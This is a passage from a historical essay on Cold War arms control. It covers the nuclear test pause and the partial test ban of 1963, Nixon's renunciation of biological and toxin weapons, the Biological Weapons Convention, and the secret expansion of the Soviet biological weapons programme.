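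The pause in testing lasted almost three years without a treaty, inspectors or a penalty for ending it. American generals and weapons laboratories wanted to resume testing, and so did the Soviet military. In early August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy told his advisers that the United States should resume fairly soon but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Fear of public reaction had delayed the Americans, but it was not enough to stop them once the Soviets had resumed.

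### Why underground tests stayed legal

A test in the atmosphere releases debris that other countries can collect far away. An underground test mostly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor. "We would not buy any plan without on-site inspection," one of their negotiators recalled in an oral history of American diplomats (ADST, 2016).

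The Geneva experts' optimism did not last long. In January 1959 American officials announced that new data showed underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Air Force had in fact overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. Scientists also showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. In theory this could make a 100-kiloton test look like half a kiloton, but hiding even 10 kilotons would have taken a hole of about a million cubic metres.

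The argument narrowed to the number of inspections. In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size. The Soviets offered three. If five of 100 such tremors were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test, they would have a 68% chance of catching at least one test with 20 visits and a 14% chance with three. If only one of the 100 were a secret test, the chances would be 20% and 3%. Even the American quota would have worked mainly against a series of tests, though intelligence could have helped inspectors choose better than at random.

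By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten on-site inspections a year, and Kennedy would have settled for five. Khrushchev would not go above three. He said the inspectors would be spies, and he had some reason to think so, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He also cared more about keeping the secrecy that had let him exaggerate his missile force than about getting a complete test ban.

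The two sides broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban, because they could not agree how to check them. The Americans and British had proposed a partial ban several times since 1959, and the Soviets had refused. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both sides wanted an agreement more, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text that month. Underground tests remained legal as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

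Fallout was only one of the reasons for the 1963 treaty. Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he hoped a treaty would put pressure on China. But a ban aimed mainly at new nuclear powers should have covered underground tests, which they could also use to develop a bomb. The partial ban fitted the public's complaint about fallout much better. The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up little by agreeing to it. Underground tests were more expensive but could give them most of what they wanted, and each could detect the other's cheating from outside its territory. In the rule H > B + p × L, both B, the benefit forgone, and L, the loss if only the rival tested in the air, were small.

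### Less fallout, more tests

The American, Soviet and British governments did no more atmospheric tests after signing the treaty. The Americans and Soviets had carried out their last ones in late 1962, so the treaty made an existing pause permanent. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until the mid-1970s and China until 1980, and from 1968 Chinese tests produced most of the new strontium-90 falling on the northern hemisphere. Even so, the world average dose fell from 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to less than 0.006 in the 1990s.

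The number of tests moved the other way. The usual counts, rounded for the two largest programmes, are as follows.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 300 | about 730 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 495 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |

The average number of American tests nearly doubled, from about 24 a year in 1951 to 1958 to about 45 a year in 1963 to 1970. But the treaty made multi-megaton tests very difficult, which the Joint Chiefs considered a disadvantage because they thought the Soviets were ahead in the biggest bombs.

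The Joint Chiefs had made their support for the treaty conditional on an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. Keeping ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the arrangement in 1993. The restraint on fallout therefore came with a commitment to continue weapons development.

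It is harder to judge whether the treaty helped later arms control. Officials at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had predicted in February 1963 that a test ban would improve the chances of other measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. These agreements fit the prediction, but both governments had other reasons to make them, including the fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany or China that had led them to cooperate in 1963.

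The opposing view is that by ending the fallout, governments also ended the public pressure that might have stopped testing altogether. Teller and Libby had expected something like this in 1958. Governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Yet even at its height, public pressure had not prevented the tests of 1961 and 1962 or settled the dispute over inspections, so a complete ban was probably out of reach in 1963. The loss of that pressure mattered later, as seismologists got better at identifying underground tests and the technical case against a full ban weakened. By then the tests no longer contaminated milk with strontium-90, and few parents were still demanding that they stop.

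## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease, and destroy the ones it had. He asked for nothing in return, whereas the test ban of 1963 had depended on the Soviet Union stopping too. He kept the country's chemical weapons, which poison people directly and which many people found just as repellent. The government has since published many of the minutes and memoranda behind the decision, which show fairly clearly why officials treated the two kinds of weapon differently.

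### Two accidents with nerve gas

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American base on Okinawa and exposed about two dozen Americans. The leak revealed that the United States had been secretly storing chemical weapons there.

Neither accident involved germs, but officials and journalists spoke of chemical and biological warfare as a single subject, "CBW", so anger about one spread easily to the other. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which critics counted as chemical warfare.

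The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of both programmes on 30 April 1969. According to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Laird expected criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review four weeks later. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of government records with commentary, calls the reasons for the review largely political and lists the Okinawa leak among them. The leak came about six weeks after Kissinger's order, so it cannot have prompted the review, but it added to the pressure while officials were working on it. In August the Senate took up an amendment to stop funding open-air tests of lethal agents unless the government certified that national security required them. The amendment became law in November.

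### The Joint Chiefs against everyone else

The Pentagon was divided. Laird had decided by the summer that the government should stop using the term "CBW" and treat the chemical and biological programmes separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep both programmes and continue research on offensive and defensive uses. The department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

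A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had meanwhile finished its own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed the recommendations on to Kissinger on 22 October and said he agreed with them.

Kissinger's staff condensed the departments' findings into ten pages, which the State Department later published as *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* (Office of the Historian). The staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The weapons were cheap, but their effects were hard to predict or confine. They were also poor for retaliation, because the United States would have to detect an attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. Biological weapons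 meant to disable rather than kill might help in a surprise attack on a poorly equipped enemy, but the staff saw no value in them as a deterrent.

On 30 October Kissinger went through the options with officials from each department. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, suggested that disabling germs might help American forces capture an island. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, replied that there was little data on how well they would work even in that case. He thought commanders would probably choose biological weapons only in rare circumstances. Nobody from another department supported Vannoy.

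By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported limiting the programme to defensive research. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told Nixon that agents and delivery systems cost only about $7 million a year. The factory could begin production in 30 days, he said, but would take two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. He thought it would be catastrophic if an enemy used germs and the United States could not respond.

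Wheeler gave ground later in the meeting. He said, "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," and that the Joint Chiefs would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. The secretary of state, William Rogers, said there was not really much disagreement. The Joint Chiefs never argued for biological weapons nearly as forcefully as they had for the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier, when they told Truman's defence secretary that a Soviet monopoly of it would be intolerable.

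Nixon announced his decision a week later. The formal orders, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined the biological programme to defensive research. Scientists could still study offensive uses as far as planning defences required. For chemical weapons, Nixon promised only not to use lethal or disabling ones first. He kept the chemical stockpile to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed, and he exempted tear gas and herbicides from the promise.

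### Why officials were willing to give up germs

Officials had several reasons for giving up biological weapons, some of which did not depend on the others. They agreed most on the weapons' low military value, though Vannoy said that the weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and nobody contradicted him. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme, points out that Nixon ended it just as 25 years of work had come to fruition. The weapons had become more capable, but commanders still had little use for a slow way of making a whole population ill. The stock was also small. Wheeler measured it in pounds, while the country had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents.

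Nuclear weapons made giving up biological weapons seem an even smaller loss. The staff thought germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and Kissinger asked why the United States would need them if it was going to use nuclear weapons anyway. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later remembered the president saying that if anybody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Mauroni finds this reasoning insufficient, because a president without biological weapons might have to choose between a nuclear war and a weaker response. Wheeler made a similar point at the meeting. The administration accepted the same objection for chemical weapons. Gas acts quickly, and a reply in kind would force the attacker's troops to work in the same masks and heavy clothing as their victims, while germs would not slow an advancing army in time.

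In the rule H > B + p × L, the benefit given up (B) was therefore small, and so was the loss if only the Soviet Union had the weapons (L). The United States could hold back even if it was certain that the Soviets would not. This mattered because its intelligence was poor. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had prepared to tell the council that the government knew very little about Soviet biological weapons. L could grow, however. Vannoy said that if a strict treaty cut nuclear arsenals, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. So the renunciation was easy partly because nuclear arsenals were already large.

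The biological programme also had few defenders in the bureaucracy. It was small, and none of the armed services had built its plans around it, whereas the Air Force had depended on a large missile force for money and prestige. Kissinger worried that even reviewing the programme might raise its priority, since he thought official neglect was "a form of tacit arms control". No large industry stood to lose from closing it. The Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, became a centre for cancer research, and the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, became one for research on poisons.

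Public revulsion gave the White House a reason to act on these judgements. On the eve of the council meeting, Laird told Kissinger that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. DuBridge wanted the decision widely publicised to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". At the meeting, Nixon called the public relations very important and asked for a positive statement within days. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon thought Lyndon Johnson could not have managed it, and that it would give the liberals on the White House staff something to think about.

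Some people also wanted to avoid advertising a cheap weapon to poorer countries. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963, when an officer at Fort Detrick told him that germs would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a country that could afford nuclear weapons had every reason not to develop a substitute for countries that could not. Participants in the 30 October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and Kissinger's staff wrote that almost any industrial nation could make them. But nobody in the minutes of the two meetings gives this as a reason for renouncing biological weapons, so it probably carried less weight with officials than with Meselson.

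Laird's strongest reason for giving up biological weapons was to save the chemical ones. "People who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare," he told the council, and he warned that the United States was close to losing its chemical capability. He hoped the renunciation would separate the chemical weapons he thought the armed forces needed from biological weapons, which nobody could justify. Two weeks after the announcement, he asked other departments to stop using the term "CBW" and to say "chemical warfare" and "biological research" instead.

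It worked only in part. The chemical stockpile survived, and the United States did not agree to give it up until joining a worldwide ban in the 1990s. But Congress and the public, as Mauroni complains, went on treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and the Army could not get money to produce new chemical ones until the Reagan administration.

Doubts about the military value of biological weapons predated the Nixon administration but had not been enough to end the programme. The accidents and protests made the programme politically harder to keep, even though its budget was small. But the protests were also aimed at chemical weapons, which the administration kept because it thought they were useful. Low military value therefore seems to have been necessary for the decision, and public anger probably determined its timing.

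### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement left unclear whether toxins, the poisons that living things make, belonged with the germs he had given up or the gases he had kept. Toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so scientists class them as chemicals, but in 1969 the only practical way to make those of military interest was to grow the organisms that produce them. On 31 December, Kissinger ordered a second review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*.

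The question is a useful test because the military case was less clear than it had been for germs. Vannoy told Kissinger's review group on 29 January 1970 that scientists had paid toxins little attention and that they "may prove to be the best thing we have". McRae was more doubtful about the toxins then available. The officials discussed three options:

- Keep the right to develop and stockpile all toxins.
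- Keep that right only for toxins that chemists could make without using living organisms.
- Renounce toxin weapons however anybody made them.

The middle option distinguished toxins by how they were made, which had a certain logic, even though both kinds would be the same substance and have the same effects on people. Other governments could not easily tell which process an American factory had used, and the United States would have just as much trouble checking theirs. Frank Shakespeare, head of the government's overseas information agency, foresaw a vast public relations problem. Richard Pedersen of the State Department said that toxins might be chemicals but were "biological in the public mind".

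The agencies divided differently than they had in November. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Gerard Smith argued for renouncing all toxins. He found the military case unpersuasive and the political costs far too high. He thought keeping the option open would damage the credibility of the November announcement, and that American interest in toxins might encourage other countries to look into them. The State Department and Shakespeare also wanted to renounce all toxins. DuBridge, in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, preferred the middle option, as did Laird's deputy, David Packard. The acting head of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wanted to keep every possibility open.

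Kissinger advised Nixon to take the middle option. He was not convinced that toxins would be very useful, but nobody yet knew where the research would lead. He was more worried about the chemical arsenal, and wrote that if the United States voluntarily gave up one chemical weapon, people would ask why it did not give up the rest. In November, Laird had cited the same concern in arguing for the renunciation of germ weapons.

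Nixon initialled Kissinger's memorandum, but somebody wrote "Option III", the complete renunciation, above his initials. Mauroni's collection describes the handwriting as unknown, while Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's 2009 study of the decision attributes it to Nixon. The White House announced on 14 February that the United States would renounce all toxin weapons.

None of these papers gives Nixon's reason for rejecting Kissinger's advice. But the case for complete renunciation rested mainly on public credibility, and little had changed on the military side since January. On 25 January a newspaper had reported the three options and the disagreement over them, so Nixon could not have chosen the middle one quietly. He most likely decided that he could not publicly defend a distinction between two ways of making the same poison.

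Giving up toxins was still not a hard sacrifice. The United States had only about 15 pounds of the lethal kinds, mostly for research, and Vannoy admitted that toxins were too low a priority for a crash programme. The case shows that a president would give up a possible military advantage to protect his credibility, but not that he would have given up a weapon his generals depended on.

| Weapon | How officials judged its military use | Decision |
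|---|---|---|
| Biological | Little, even for retaliation | Renounced |
| Toxins | Uncertain, perhaps useful later | Renounced |
| Lethal chemical | Needed to deter or answer a Soviet chemical attack | Kept for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Already in use in Vietnam | Kept, including for first use |

In 1975 Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins and biological agents despite Nixon's orders.

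### Meselson's influence

Writers most often credit Meselson with the renunciation. He had known Kissinger at Harvard, and the two met again by chance at an airport while the administration was considering the subject, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Wampler reports that Meselson gave Kissinger studies showing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited uses. These warnings reached someone with power before the decision, and officials went on to make the same argument.

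But several other people were making the same case. Laird, who asked for the review, had political reasons of his own, and the president's science advisers recommended renunciation independently of Kissinger's staff. Meselson had also had much less effect earlier, when he helped to organise a petition that more than 5,000 scientists signed. It went to the White House in 1967, and Johnson's officials discussed it, but the biological programme continued. By 1969 Meselson had a friend in the White House, but the sheep had also died, the war in Vietnam had gone on for two more years, and the defence secretary wanted to be rid of the programme.

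In January 1970, Meselson circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", which the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. He wanted the United States to renounce all toxins. Nixon did so against Kissinger's advice, so if Meselson's paper influenced the decision, it was probably through somebody other than Kissinger. The paper appeared in the Congressional Record only on 18 February, four days after the announcement.

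Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the renunciation in his memoirs, so neither left an account of what persuaded him. Most likely, Meselson gave Kissinger a clear and trustworthy version of a case that already had support inside the government. Without Meselson, the decision might have come later or covered less, but it would probably still have come, since every agency but one was in favour.

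### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The draft left out chemical weapons because an agreement on biological weapons alone looked easier to reach. Kissinger's staff pointed out that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited its own programme to defence. After the renunciation, it could do so while giving up almost nothing more, and Nixon endorsed the draft's aims in the same statement that announced the renunciation.

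The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and that August the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts of a treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

Members of the 1972 convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them, and must destroy what they have or turn it to peaceful uses within nine months. The convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It did not explicitly ban their use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited. On chemical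 weapons, members promised only to continue negotiating.

Under the convention's wording, legality depended largely on intention. A laboratory may keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. American officials had already struggled with this distinction in their own programme. Vannoy thought that researchers needed offensive weapons to test defences. McRae suggested drawing the line at engineering work for mass production, but he agreed that a foreign government would have trouble seeing the difference. On 30 October Vannoy had told the group that without site visits the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether another country was producing biological weapons.

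In 1972 governments banned biological weapons even though they could not verify compliance. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban had faced a similar problem with underground explosions and had left them out of the treaty. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspectors on its territory, and American officials expected complications if inspectors came to American plants. But the United States had less reason to insist on inspections. William Cargo of the State Department had observed that verification would matter less if the country confined itself to research. Pedersen added that once the United States had limited itself, any restraint a treaty placed on others would be a gain. If L was as small as officials believed, a Soviet violation would do the United States little military harm.

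Some officials had objected that supporting such a treaty would weaken the American position against unverifiable agreements on other weapons. Support for the treaty also relied on a judgement about military value that might not last, or that another government might not share. A government that thought biological weapons were useful could sign and keep working in secret with little risk of exposure. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that drew up and looked after the treaty, signed it and continued its weapons work in secret.

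The convention's enforcement is also weak. It created no organisation to inspect laboratories or collect evidence. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and in 1972 these included both superpowers. The British had proposed a separate UN procedure for investigating complaints, but the American and Soviet drafts dropped it.

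Even in the United States the renunciation did not produce quick ratification. According to the *Preface* to the published records from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Nixon's announcement was supposed to help both the Geneva Protocol and a biological weapons treaty through the Senate, but the Senate approved neither during his first term. Senators disputed his claim that the Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides, and they approved the two agreements only in December 1974, after he had resigned.

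Governments later spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, doubting that inspectors could verify compliance and fearing that they would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Two decades later, governments had still not agreed on a replacement.

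## The Soviet expansion of biological weapons after 1971

At the end of 1971, a few months after Moscow and Washington had agreed on a draft treaty banning biological weapons, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, as Leitenberg (2014) reported in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The programme dated from 1928 and had relied on germs found in nature and on traditional breeding, but it was now to use genetic engineering.

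Historians know far less about this decision than about Nixon's. The Soviet records are closed, and Russia has made it a crime to reveal anything about the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists. Most had worked in the civilian branch, where, Zilinskas says, even managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. The officers who ran the military side have only ever denied that they were making weapons.

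### Generals with doubts

It is not clear that Soviet commanders valued biological weapons more than American commanders did. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) describes a top-secret decree of August 1967 that judged the American chemical and biological programme extensive and successful and called for the Soviet Union to match it. Garthoff never obtained the decree itself, only a reference to it in an index of closed files. Yet by the end of the 1960s the Soviet biological work had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, recalled that the military command considered shutting it down. Some defence officials complained that it was not solving any problems and, like their American counterparts in 1969, thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have encouraged the Soviet doubters.

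Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, remembered similar attitudes. His memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes generals who wanted weapons that exploded and distrusted the extravagant claims of enthusiasts for germ weapons. Even after the leadership had approved the expansion, the defence ministry was "not enthused" and partly kept to its older methods, according to slides from a University of Maryland (2013) talk.

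Zilinskas nevertheless thinks probably nobody on the General Staff opposed acquiring new kinds of weapons through biotechnology. An officer could well have dismissed the existing germs and still been curious about better ones. But if the generals were as doubtful as Domaradskij and Alibek remembered, somebody had to persuade them.

### Ovchinnikov's appeal

Soviet biology was in a bad state, largely because of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He taught that a new environment could change an organism's inherited traits, and convinced Stalin that his methods would multiply harvests. The state suppressed genetics on his behalf and sent dissenting scientists to prison camps. A few geneticists survived by working under false pretences in institutes of physics and chemistry. Lysenko lost his political protection in 1964, but some of his followers still ran laboratories. In the early 1970s, most Soviet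 microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

Yuri Ovchinnikov did understand it, and he knew how to deal with the Communist Party. He had joined at 28, and in 1970, still in his thirties, he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences. He advised both the Politburo and the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. Alibek and Handelman add that he gave private lectures on genetics to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who was nearly in awe of senior scientists. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov warned of American germ weapons because he saw the West pulling further ahead and had decided that only the military would pay to catch up quickly.

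According to a second-hand account by the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov's memorandum called the new biology vital to national defence and asked the state to commit large resources to it over a long period. Ovchinnikov had reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme housed in secret cities. That date is very unlikely to be right, since chemists discovered fission only in December 1938. The best-known Soviet appeal of this kind is a letter that the physicist Georgy Flyorov sent Stalin in 1942, after he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. If Flyorov's letter was the model, Ovchinnikov was copying an appeal whose warning about a rival had proved correct.

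The memorandum's authorship and date are just as uncertain. Pasechnik spoke of one author and dated it to 1970 or early 1971. The University of Maryland slides date it to 1971 and list four authors, including Ovchinnikov and the virologist Viktor Zhdanov. Alibek and Handelman say Ovchinnikov approached the defence ministry in 1972, which would be too late to explain a decision made at the end of 1971. Their date fits the science better, because biologists first published experiments joining DNA from different sources in 1972. But Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West and may have anticipated these experiments. Alibek did not join the programme until 1975, so he also had the story second-hand.

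Zhdanov had dreamed of eradicating smallpox. His widow told The American Prospect that he spoke out passionately against biological weapons and that she never knew of any secret work. Domaradskij disputed her account, saying the men had discussed the work at the table in front of their wives, and she answered that you cannot believe everything he says.

Most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov won over the leadership. Several added that he had no real interest in weapons and wanted political power, and money to give to scientists he favoured. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine, and another version replaces the drugs with vaccines and the weapon with a virus.

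The evidence that biology as a whole benefited is better. In 1974 the government issued a second edict, to speed up biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. In 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that Brezhnev had personally backed him in modernising Soviet biology, for the sake of medicine and agriculture. He would hardly have mentioned weapons to an American, so we can't tell from this remark what he had told Brezhnev.

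Leitenberg also argued in a talk that biologists pushed for the weapons programme as a quick way to rebuild their field, according to Wellerstein's notes in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Wellerstein compares them with American oceanographers, who got a lot of money during the Cold War by making their interests look relevant to submarine warfare. Scientists can win funding this way most easily when their government fears falling behind and cannot see what the other side is doing. Ovchinnikov's claim was about what American laboratories might do with a technique that barely existed, and no Soviet official could have disproved it.

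### A decision few people could question

Brezhnev's support mattered, but he left the choice of weapons to the armed forces. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons, and that he let the defence minister decide what forces the country needed. The rest of the Politburo seldom challenged the military either.

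Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a physician, was the General Staff officer responsible for biological weapons. Stalin had decorated him for evacuating about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov during the Second World War. He had run the biological programme for most of the time since 1953 and wanted to keep it. With Ovchinnikov's argument, he could tell the sceptics that even if they were right about the existing weapons, they still had to worry about what the Americans would make next.

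Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably also told his colleagues that the United States had only pretended to stop its biological weapons work and had moved it to universities and private companies. The story was false but plausible, because before 1969 the American programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms. In 1970 an American army journal had also opened an issue with an article on the possibility of "ethnic weapons". In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed that the American government did too. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, also often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their favourite projects.

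In Washington, Kissinger had made the Joint Chiefs defend their programme to the State Department and the president's science advisers. Smirnov faced no such questioning, because hardly anyone knew enough to object. The Soviet government classified biological weapons even more highly than nuclear ones, and only a few people on the General Staff knew that an expansion was under discussion. Zilinskas believes that the planners left out even the party department in charge of the defence industry. The Soviet Union also had no independent press or legislature to take up the subject, as American journalists and senators had done after the nerve gas accidents.

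Secrecy probably also made the programme more attractive to Soviet leaders. They had good reason to think they could break the treaty without getting caught, and an enemy who did not know about a new germ could not prepare for it. They may have had other motives too. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and the General Staff thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons. Brezhnev also faced opposition at home to better relations with Washington. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue massive military programmes.

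Much of this is inferred from how the Soviet military handled other weapons. Zilinskas relies heavily on a two-volume study of Soviet strategy based on interviews with senior planners, and neither volume contains the word "biological".

### What Moscow made of the American renunciation

Soviet officials had a chance to see that the American programme was closing. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited with a group he led to former weapons buildings that the United States was converting to cancer research. He later complained that the visit had been superficial.

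Alibek and Handelman write that when Alibek reported to his first laboratory in 1975, a KGB officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had signed a treaty against biological weapons, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek agreed, having been taught since school that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country. The conversation took five minutes, and he says no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

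Wellerstein thinks the Soviets were completely convinced that the Americans were cheating, because they would have done the same. The University of Maryland slides instead attribute the expansion to the end of the American programme, which the Soviet Union saw as an opportunity to gain an advantage. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of Soviet intelligence had the raw reports and knew the United States had given up its biological weapons, though they may not have told anyone else.

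In the rule H > B + p × L, Soviet leaders would have built out of fear of an American monopoly (L) if they thought the Americans were still at work, or to gain a weapon that nobody else was developing (B) if they knew the Americans had stopped. In the second case, p was close to zero, the warning about a rival was only a pretext, and Nixon's renunciation made the Soviet programme more tempting.

The KGB would have told junior scientists the same thing whichever view the leaders held, so its statements to them don't show which view that was. Officials may also have disagreed. Smirnov could have exploited a fear he did not share, and the generals he was trying to persuade could have taken it seriously.

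### The double-agent messages

The United States itself helped spread the story that it was cheating. From about 1965, the FBI and the U.S. Army used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they sent word that a secret offensive biological programme was continuing. One of these agents was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer working for the Americans. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Nobody seems to have found a way to retract the messages. Wellerstein points out that the Soviets would hardly have believed an announcement that part of their intelligence was made up.

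According to Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, told a conference at Princeton that an FBI and Army double-agent deception may have spurred the Soviets to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents.

Leitenberg calls the messages "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that they did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers that he and Zilinskas obtained never mention the messages, nor do any accounts of the 1971 memorandum. None of the people they interviewed had heard of the messages. Soviet intelligence also never identified a site where the supposed American work was going on.

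This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. Most of the scientists had no access to high-level intelligence, so they would not have known about a GRU report even if Brezhnev had received one. Leitenberg also spoke to former Politburo staff and diplomats. Their ignorance of such a report is stronger evidence, but they too were describing a later period. The messages could have had some influence, since they arrived in the two years before the end of 1971.

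Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas is more open on the point than his testimony. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes its statement that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet work on anthrax. The two positions are compatible, because false intelligence could have enlarged one part of a programme that the leadership would have approved anyway. Many Soviet officials already believed the claim in the messages, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had other ways of making the same case, so the expansion would probably have gone ahead without Polyakov.

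### Biopreparat

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as an ordinary pharmaceutical enterprise, to run the civilian side of the new programme. Most accounts date its founding to 1973, when biologists in the West were about to pause some of their own gene-splicing experiments because of the danger.

According to Alibek and Handelman, the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat, and cost close to a billion dollars in 1990. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. GAO's *Biological Weapons*, a report by the audit office of the U.S. Congress, reports up to 15,000 scientists and researchers at the former Soviet institutes. That number does not necessarily conflict with Alibek's, which includes production workers and equipment designers.

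Most of the staff were not supposed to know what they were working on. Managers told some of them that the work was civilian and others that it was for defence against germ attacks. At one large institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know that it was developing weapons, though Domaradskij thought only an infant could have failed to guess. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty, which does not fit Alibek's memory of his KGB interview. The newspaper *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had come into force, but left out the articles stating what it banned.

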